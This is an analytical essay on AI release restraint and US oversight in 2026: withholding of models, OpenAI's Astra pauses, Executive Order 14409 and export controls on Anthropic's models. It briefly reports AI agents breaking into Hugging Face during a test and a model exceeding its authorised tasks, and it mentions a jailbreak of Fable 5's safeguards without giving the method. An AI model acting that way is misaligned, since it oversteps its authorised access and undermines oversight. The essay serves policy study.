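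Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), three researchers at Salesforce, expected self-regulation to fail. In *Pretrained AI Models*, they pointed out that OpenAI had restricted only the distribution of its model, not the research. AI developers compete on public leaderboards, where each new score becomes the next target, and people in such contests are bad at judging when to stop. They also argued that learning that something can be done often spurs imitators more than a detailed description of how to do it. If they are right, announcing that a model is too dangerous to release could speed up a rival's attempt to build one.

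The GPT-2 case is still evidence that developers can follow another developer's example without the threat of a penalty. But the followers were mostly small companies and academic groups, and they gave up little by delaying a text generator that nobody had yet turned into a large business. In the release game, their payoff from releasing alone would have been much less than 4.

Release norms changed afterwards mostly for commercial reasons. In 2020, OpenAI did not publish GPT-3 but sold access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues noted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that this had become fairly common among developers of the most advanced language models. An API lets a company charge its users as well as monitor them, so the spread of APIs is weak evidence of how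 much developers would sacrifice for safety.

Goldstein and colleagues were less hopeful about stricter controls, such as reviewing each customer's purpose, because a developer that imposes them can lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had jointly published good practices for releasing language models in 2022, but it was too early to say whether other developers would adopt them.

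Staging the release of a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run it independently, never became standard. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access through its own service first, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares the timing of five well-known releases. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model. The weights for Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, waited 11 days with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Commey picked these cases to show a range, so they don't establish an average.

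### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists had already managed a voluntary pause in some research, which is harder than a staged release. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried that altered bacteria could escape the laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

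Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.

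Congress never made these guidelines law, but the NIH funded most of the research in the United States and could withdraw its money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, penalised him through his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years. LeRoy Walters, who later served on the agency's advisory committee, describes the case in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He adds that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to the committee for review, although those who depended on federal grants were mainly academic scientists. He estimates that the whole effort set the field back by two or three years at most.

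The voluntary pause held for about seven months before the conference, and then a powerful funder took over. The biologists had some advantages that AI companies lack. They had asked for a pause with a clear purpose and a meeting at the end, and few of them had a product to sell. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NIH. Investors and customers fund it, and most of them want the models released.

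### OpenAI and Google in 2026

Altman first responded to Mythos Preview in April with ridicule. Four months later, OpenAI slowed its own work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach "critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

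OpenAI formally rated Astra critical on 1 September and began to release it two days later. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The release began less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning, and it looked a lot like Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

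In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, the one proposal it could carry out without others' agreement. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside a company could also examine models that never go on sale.

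News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on 28 September. Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and initially restricted who could use it (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Within six months of the Mythos announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each launched a top model with some restriction on access.

### Imitation and common causes

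Companies that build similar models at about the same time will run into similar dangers, so they may all hold back without copying one another. If OpenAI would have restricted Astra anyway, Anthropic's decision in April did not cause the restriction.

Most of the evidence on Astra suggests that the slowdown had causes inside OpenAI. The company had begun to treat its models as a serious cyber risk before anyone outside Anthropic was discussing Mythos. On 5 February, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex under its "high" cyber level as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If Anthropic's example had been enough by itself, it should have affected GPT-5.5, but OpenAI put that model on general sale. OpenAI slowed down only after it had a more capable model and a serious incident of its own.

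Anthropic's example may have influenced how OpenAI released its model more than the decision to restrict it. By September OpenAI could see that Anthropic had split one model into a public version and a version for vetted users, and still had customers. That made the same plan easier to defend to investors and staff, whatever first prompted it. But both companies had the same problem, and a separate version for trusted defenders is a fairly obvious solution, so the similarity is only weak evidence of copying.

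Anthropic's example is even less necessary to explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's behaviour in OpenAI's own tests would have given even a company with no competitors a reason to delay. Amodei's essay may have made the delay less embarrassing, but the dates alone can't show that.

Argon's restricted launch is harder to interpret, because software companies also restrict launches for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished features. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House the day before. Political pressure could have made all three similarly cautious.

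The evaluator pledge is the clearest case of imitation. Altman responded to a named proposal by promising to match it, and there is no obvious reason he would have made the same promise that week on his own. But the promise was only to admit testers, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up sales, and OpenAI remained free to release whatever the testers examined. ANI's account includes no penalty for either company if it breaks the promise. In the model by Han and colleagues, promises work because those who break them are penalized.

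Anthropic paused its general releases on 30 November, two months after OpenAI had shelved a finished model, so by the end of the year each company could have influenced the other. A developer that held back after that might have been copying either company or reacting to the same worrying test results.

Better evidence of a norm would be a company holding back a model when its own tests, lawyers and government had given it no reason to, and saying it did so because its competitors had. Neither OpenAI nor Google had done this by the end of September. The scrutiny in the release game is more plausible. By autumn, a company that sold a model with unrestricted cyber abilities would have had to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both thought this unwise. In April, by contrast, it was mostly Anthropic that faced awkward questions, for holding back.

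### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already shown how weak a developer's promise to hold back on its own can be. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, a change Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

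Anthropic's old policy committed it to accepting a payoff of 1 in the release game if necessary, and Anthropic withdrew the policy before it had to do so. Its reasoning is easy to defend, since a careful company that falls behind may lose any influence over how others build AI. But the same reasoning leads both developers to release in the prisoner's dilemma.

The new condition, that a company will pause only while it is ahead, is also a poor basis for a norm. In Han and colleagues' model, the successful strategy is to be careful when the other side promises to be careful too, which gives that side a reason to promise. The new condition gives rivals no such reason, and they can release the company from any duty to pause by catching up.

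Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview. The two decisions are compatible, because the pledge concerned developing models and the April decision concerned releasing one, at a time when Anthropic seemed to be ahead. Together they suggest that Anthropic will hold back when it has a comfortable lead. After February, competitors had less reason than before to be confident that it would hold back in a close race.

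### Open-weight models

A norm among three American companies would not cover developers that publish their weights. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and skilled users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Commey notes that the institute's earlier evaluations, from January to September 2025, had shown a lag of six to ten months. The newer figure is rough because it rests partly on a handful of simulated networks.

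If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models with similar cyber abilities would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's nine-week delay was well short of that lag, so open-weight models did not make it pointless, but they do limit how long withholding can keep such abilities out of circulation. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

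Withholding might also lengthen the lag, because other developers can't easily train their models on the answers of a model they can't access. The four-month lag was measured when companies sold their best models soon after finishing them, so it may understate the lag behind a model that only 50 organisations can use.

Developers of open-weight models also have different incentives. A company that gives its model away may be trying to undercut a competitor's product or to get programmers used to its technology. It gains most when the best closed models are unavailable. Scrutiny from American customers and officials matters less to a company whose market and regulators are in China.

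### Whom withholding delays

In a July 2026 paper, Commey asks whether such a delay helps at all. A state agency that can't buy a withheld model may steal it, train a copy on its answers or wait for a foreign equivalent. A small hospital that wants to find security flaws in its own systems has fewer options. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers.

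The paper compares four policies:

- controlled access through the developer;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication of the weights;
- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

It divides users into sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. While a model is withheld, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find substitutes at a constant yearly rate. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. If both groups find the model equally useful, publishing it at the start would therefore give defenders a larger gain than sophisticated attackers at that point.

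There is still a case against publication. Opportunistic attackers, such as amateurs with no skill at stealing or training AI systems, have almost no other way to get the ability, so a public release gives them nearly all of it. The model also includes a one-off penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can take them back.

The second policy is the closest to Project Glasswing, although Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos and kept control of the public version. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts for a time t in years, the probability that a typical defender succeeds is

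μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

The baseline deployment rate is 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes about five months on average. At that rate, a nine-week head start succeeds about 33% of the time and a full year about 70%. The nine-week figure understates Anthropic's chances, since the safeguards on the June release still held most attackers back, but it shows why the number of repaired flaws matters more than the number of weeks. If defenders are slow (a deployment rate of 0.5) and attackers are quick (a substitution rate of 4), even an unlimited head start succeeds only one time in nine.

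With the baseline figures, early access for 1.72 years followed by publication ranks slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, and controlled access ranks third. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of inputs and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it.

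Commey openly states several strong assumptions. The developer is assumed to stick to its announced plan, and a substitute is assumed to be either good enough or useless. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute, independent of the other group's chance, which rules out a single leak that serves both. The inputs are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured how quickly real attackers or defenders find substitutes. The lag of open-weight models can't replace that measurement, since a model may be available for months before a particular group can use it, and some attackers may steal one sooner.

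Commey also treats the rate at which attackers find substitutes as fixed, but it depends partly on other developers. Each time a rival releases a comparable model, attackers have another substitute. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of the quarter of combinations where attackers found substitutes most slowly, but in only 12.9% of the quarter where they found them fastest. Holding back is therefore worth more when others do it too, even to a developer that cares about preventing harm and not about sales.

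## From Claude Mythos Preview to the executive order of June 2026

The US government could change the rules for all of Anthropic's competitors, including any that ignored its example. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on government access to the most capable models before release. The order is the strongest case for spillover in 2026, particularly because Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office, but it is much harder to show that the withholding caused it.

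### From the banks to the White House

The leak in late March had revealed that the model existed, but the government's visible response began after the formal announcement on 7 April. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* reports that three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hastily called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. Within days Bessent told an audience that Mythos was a "step function change in abilities", according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

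Administration officials met Amodei on 17 April, and the White House afterwards took a far more conciliatory tone towards Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon over the supply chain label. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) credits the change in tone partly to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy but took Bessent's worries about the financial sector seriously.

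Around the end of April, officials began to involve other companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met with technology and security companies and separately with their trade groups. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026).

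The plans became public on 4 May, when the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order to create a working group of executives and officials to develop ways to vet new models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one option, a review overseen by the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them.

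The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so voluntary review now covered five leading developers instead of two. But Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can hardly have completed them all in the four weeks since the Mythos announcement, so the new agreements extended an existing practice. CAISI may also have been negotiating these agreements before April.

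On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an order under which future models would reach the public once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The comparison suggested much stricter oversight than voluntary testing, since a drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

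### The signing that Trump cancelled

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and feared it would hinder America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, phoned Trump that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Sacks told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

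PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI among the supporters. One complaint was that a long government review might stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. A less principled explanation is that some of the chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies, according to reports repeated in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

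Trump faced opposing pressures from his own supporters. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory. Inside the government, Bessent wanted the order signed. E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* describes his private alarm at the slow pace of work and his friction with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who was responsible for what.

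Twelve days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, thought the order was a mistake. He called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" and said it surprised him, in comments that thezvi collected in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

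### What the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. Agencies have to secure federal networks and hire more specialists, and the Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The part about new models is section 3. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

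1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting several other offices, have 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the NSA determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
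4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order contains no penalty for developers that do not take part.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to give its views on who the partners should be. A developer that cooperates fully could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

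Section 3 provides for access but doesn't require agencies to report what they find, recommend safeguards or advise a developer to delay. Ball asked what the intelligence services would do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could use the time to find flaws in government systems, which would be useful but wouldn't check the developer's safeguards.

The definition is also narrow because its threshold measures only cyber capability. GPT-6.1 Astra's main problem in September was that it went beyond its authorised tasks, and a model like that would be covered only if its cyber capability also met the threshold. A model intended only for internal use has no release date from which to count back 30 days, although its developer could still submit it voluntarily.

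Because the test and the threshold are classified, many researchers won't know whether the model they are training is covered. The secrecy also limits the order's use as a norm, since rivals and customers can't hold a company to a threshold they don't know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could do the same with AI models by publishing a rough capability screen and keeping the detailed tests classified.

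### Whether the earlier draft was mandatory

Accounts differ on whether the draft that Trump refused to sign made review mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review that industry lobbying reduced to a voluntary 30-day one. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the earlier version was voluntary too.

The Next Web is wrong about the leaked draft of late May, which Gizmodo printed in full. The draft has the same "voluntary framework" and the same clause ruling out mandatory licensing as the signed order. Its access period was up to 90 days, instead of 30 in the signed order. The other differences in section 3 are small changes of wording.

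An even earlier version might have been mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* refers to an early, unsigned draft that would have required vetting. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that some people pushed for a mandatory system and that Sacks secured a voluntary one. The same source credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with pushing for a ban on licensing. That ban was already in the leaked draft, so if the source is right, they won it before the cancelled ceremony. No mandatory text has surfaced, and the claim rests on unnamed sources.

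A mandatory order would also have had a weak legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him. So even if officials retreated from a mandatory draft, they may have given up little that they could have enforced.

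Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 was a concession to developers. Chilson had pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, so a 90-day wait could have made a model out of date before it went on sale. A shorter wait makes a voluntary scheme easier to join but gives testers less time.

### The framework that nobody published

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not release the framework. Although the order classifies the test but not the framework, an official said the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

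White House staff went through the document with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those companies agreed to the arrangement, while developers who weren't invited had to guess at the document's contents.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these people describe a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but say the framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in each review.

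The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, but developers of open models could give the government access before publishing the weights, as closed developers can. Because open models with similar capabilities follow closed ones within months, excluding them limits how long the review can make a difference.

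Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Testers would then examine something close to what customers will get, but they would start late. A review of the finished Mythos Preview would have missed most of the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff were using it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown about it, including which models it covered. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell whether anyone has used it. The best-known government intervention in a launch under the order was the limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in late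 June, five weeks before the framework was finished.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could plausibly have been reviewed after August. OpenAI first warned about the model 27 days before starting its release, which would fit a 30-day access period, but the company's work on its own controls would explain the gap equally well. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because there is no public threshold or list of reviewed models.

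### What caused the order

Four overlapping factors could have led to the order. Each would have led officials to say slightly different things and act at slightly different times.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The capability itself | Officials talk about what such models can do, and worry about any model that can do it, whether or not it is on sale |
| Its disclosure | The response starts when officials and the public learn of the capability, even if the model has existed for some time |
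| The decision to withhold | Officials give Anthropic's restraint as a reason, or write a rule that asks other developers to do the same |
| Existing security politics | Similar proposals were under way before April, and the order resembles them |

The timing favours disclosure over withholding as the explanation for the officials' response. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for weeks, but Bessent and Powell called in the banks only after the announcement. They did not do so after the earlier leak, which revealed the model before Anthropic had announced any decision about its release. That is only weak evidence that withholding mattered, because a draft found among stray files is much less convincing than a company's published test results. Officials therefore had good reason to react more strongly in April even if they cared only about the capability.

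Officials mostly talked about AI's capabilities, and none of the statements described here gives Anthropic's restraint as a reason for acting. Bessent spoke of a change in abilities, and Hassett of future models that could create vulnerabilities. The order's opening section refers to the "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI, and the order mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that after the signing, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a way of "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security".

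Journalists have linked Mythos to the order more firmly than officials have. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the risks of models like Mythos motivated White House officials to draft the order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, writes that Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft. Neither quotes an official saying so. They are probably right, but the model's abilities could have prompted the order whether or not its developer had withheld it.

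Sacks made the most explicit argument based on developers' restraint, which he treated as a reason for less oversight. According to Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, he said that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public.

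Hassett's remarks suggest that withholding played a more helpful role. He said "Mythos is the first", and MeriTalk's *White House weighs safety reviews for frontier AI models* reports that he expected the government to apply the order, or whatever else it used, to Mythos first. Pre-release checks could begin with Mythos only because Anthropic had not released it. If the company had put it on general sale in April, officials would have been discussing what to do about a product that customers already had. Withholding the model also gave officials some time to think.

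Existing politics also explains part of the order. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) says the White House cyber office had been working on a security framework before Mythos. Under that plan, the Pentagon would have led tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. The plan is evidence that some new security measure was coming, but it doesn't show that officials were already planning early access to commercial models. Several ideas in the order also date from President Biden's 2023 order, and CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already provided for access before release.

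The order has the Treasury lead the cybersecurity clearinghouse and help develop the test for covered models, although CISA or the government's standards institute would be the more natural choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that this reflects Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. The Treasury's prominence suggests that the order grew at least partly out of the scare about banks, since an order based only on older security plans would probably have kept the Treasury in the background.

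GPT-5.5 makes it harder to argue that the order depended on withholding. Even without Anthropic's announcement, officials would soon have faced similar abilities in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling by early May. They might have taken longer to notice those abilities, or noticed them only after an attack.

So disclosure of the capability was probably the main cause of the executive order. Bessent conveyed the alarm from the banks to the White House, and older security plans supplied some of the order's content. Withholding the model seems to have been a smaller cause. It worked partly through the disclosure, because test results get more attention when a company refuses to sell its best model than when it publishes them while selling it. The size of this effect can't be measured, because Anthropic announced the capability and the decision to withhold the model on the same day.

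### The trusted-partner clause and Project Glasswing

The clause on trusted partners looks like the best evidence that Anthropic's decision shaped the order. Like Project Glasswing, the order would give chosen defenders early access, but it would cover every covered model and begin with a period of government access.

The order doesn't mention Glasswing, so the claim that its drafters copied the programme is an inference from this resemblance and the dates. Officials could have arrived at the clause without Anthropic's example. Security researchers have long told software makers about a flaw before publishing it, and the same logic leads fairly directly to giving defenders a new hacking tool first. Frazier and Ball had also proposed a similar "kick the tires" period.

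The dispute over the extra 70 organisations somewhat strengthens the inference. It shows the White House was watching Glasswing's membership closely and wanted a say in it about a month before the order gave officials a formal role in choosing partners. On this reading, officials took the idea of early access from Anthropic and changed who controls it. Anthropic expanded Glasswing on the day Trump signed the order.

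Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies, while the order mentions helping organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations find it hardest to obtain such tools themselves, so early access could help them most, provided they have staff who can use the tools.

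Letting officials influence the list creates a risk that Anthropic's private programme did not. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the clause against companies that have quarrelled with the administration. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

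### How much oversight the order added

As written, the order provides for voluntary review, the second step on the ladder of oversight, which the United States had already reached through CAISI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that concern about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". Hatheway had argued in May, before there was a draft, that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, especially when the companies under review help design the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as broadly continuing the existing approach. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short, and notes that the order came with no new money.

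Others see a large change. Cameron calls the order a "fundamental shift" from the administration's hands-off approach. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as the first time the administration has engaged directly in evaluating models before release. That overlooks the work CAISI was already doing, but Ropes & Gray is right that putting an intelligence agency in charge was new. The firm also expects a voluntary scheme with wide participation to become a standard that companies can't easily ignore. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order builds the government test a mandatory system would need to tell when a model has become dangerous.

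Both sides can be right, because they compare the 2026 order with different earlier policies. Its formal process for seeing models before release is a clear reversal of the administration's position in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. But it requires less of developers than Biden's order, which was one step higher on the ladder because it obliged them to give the government the results of their own safety tests.

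Some critics think the word "voluntary" was misleading from the start. When the order was released, thezvi predicted that leading developers would have no real choice about taking part. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this turned the framework into a de facto licensing system. If so, the pressure came from export controls and not from the order, which gave the government no way to hold back a model.

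The new arrangements gave the public little information. The framework stayed private, and in June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. In April outsiders could compare Anthropic's claims with the British institute's published results, but the American process gives them no such check, even when the government has tested the model.

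## Government control of releases, case by case

The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Two weeks later, the White House got OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own models. Officials had published no general rule that covered either case.

### Anthropic's models in June

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

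That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too. Axios reports that at least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

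On 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

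Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

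Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, notify officials of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but after the dispute the government had firmer promises of early access than the executive order could require.

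### The legal power and the stated reasons

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular buyers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

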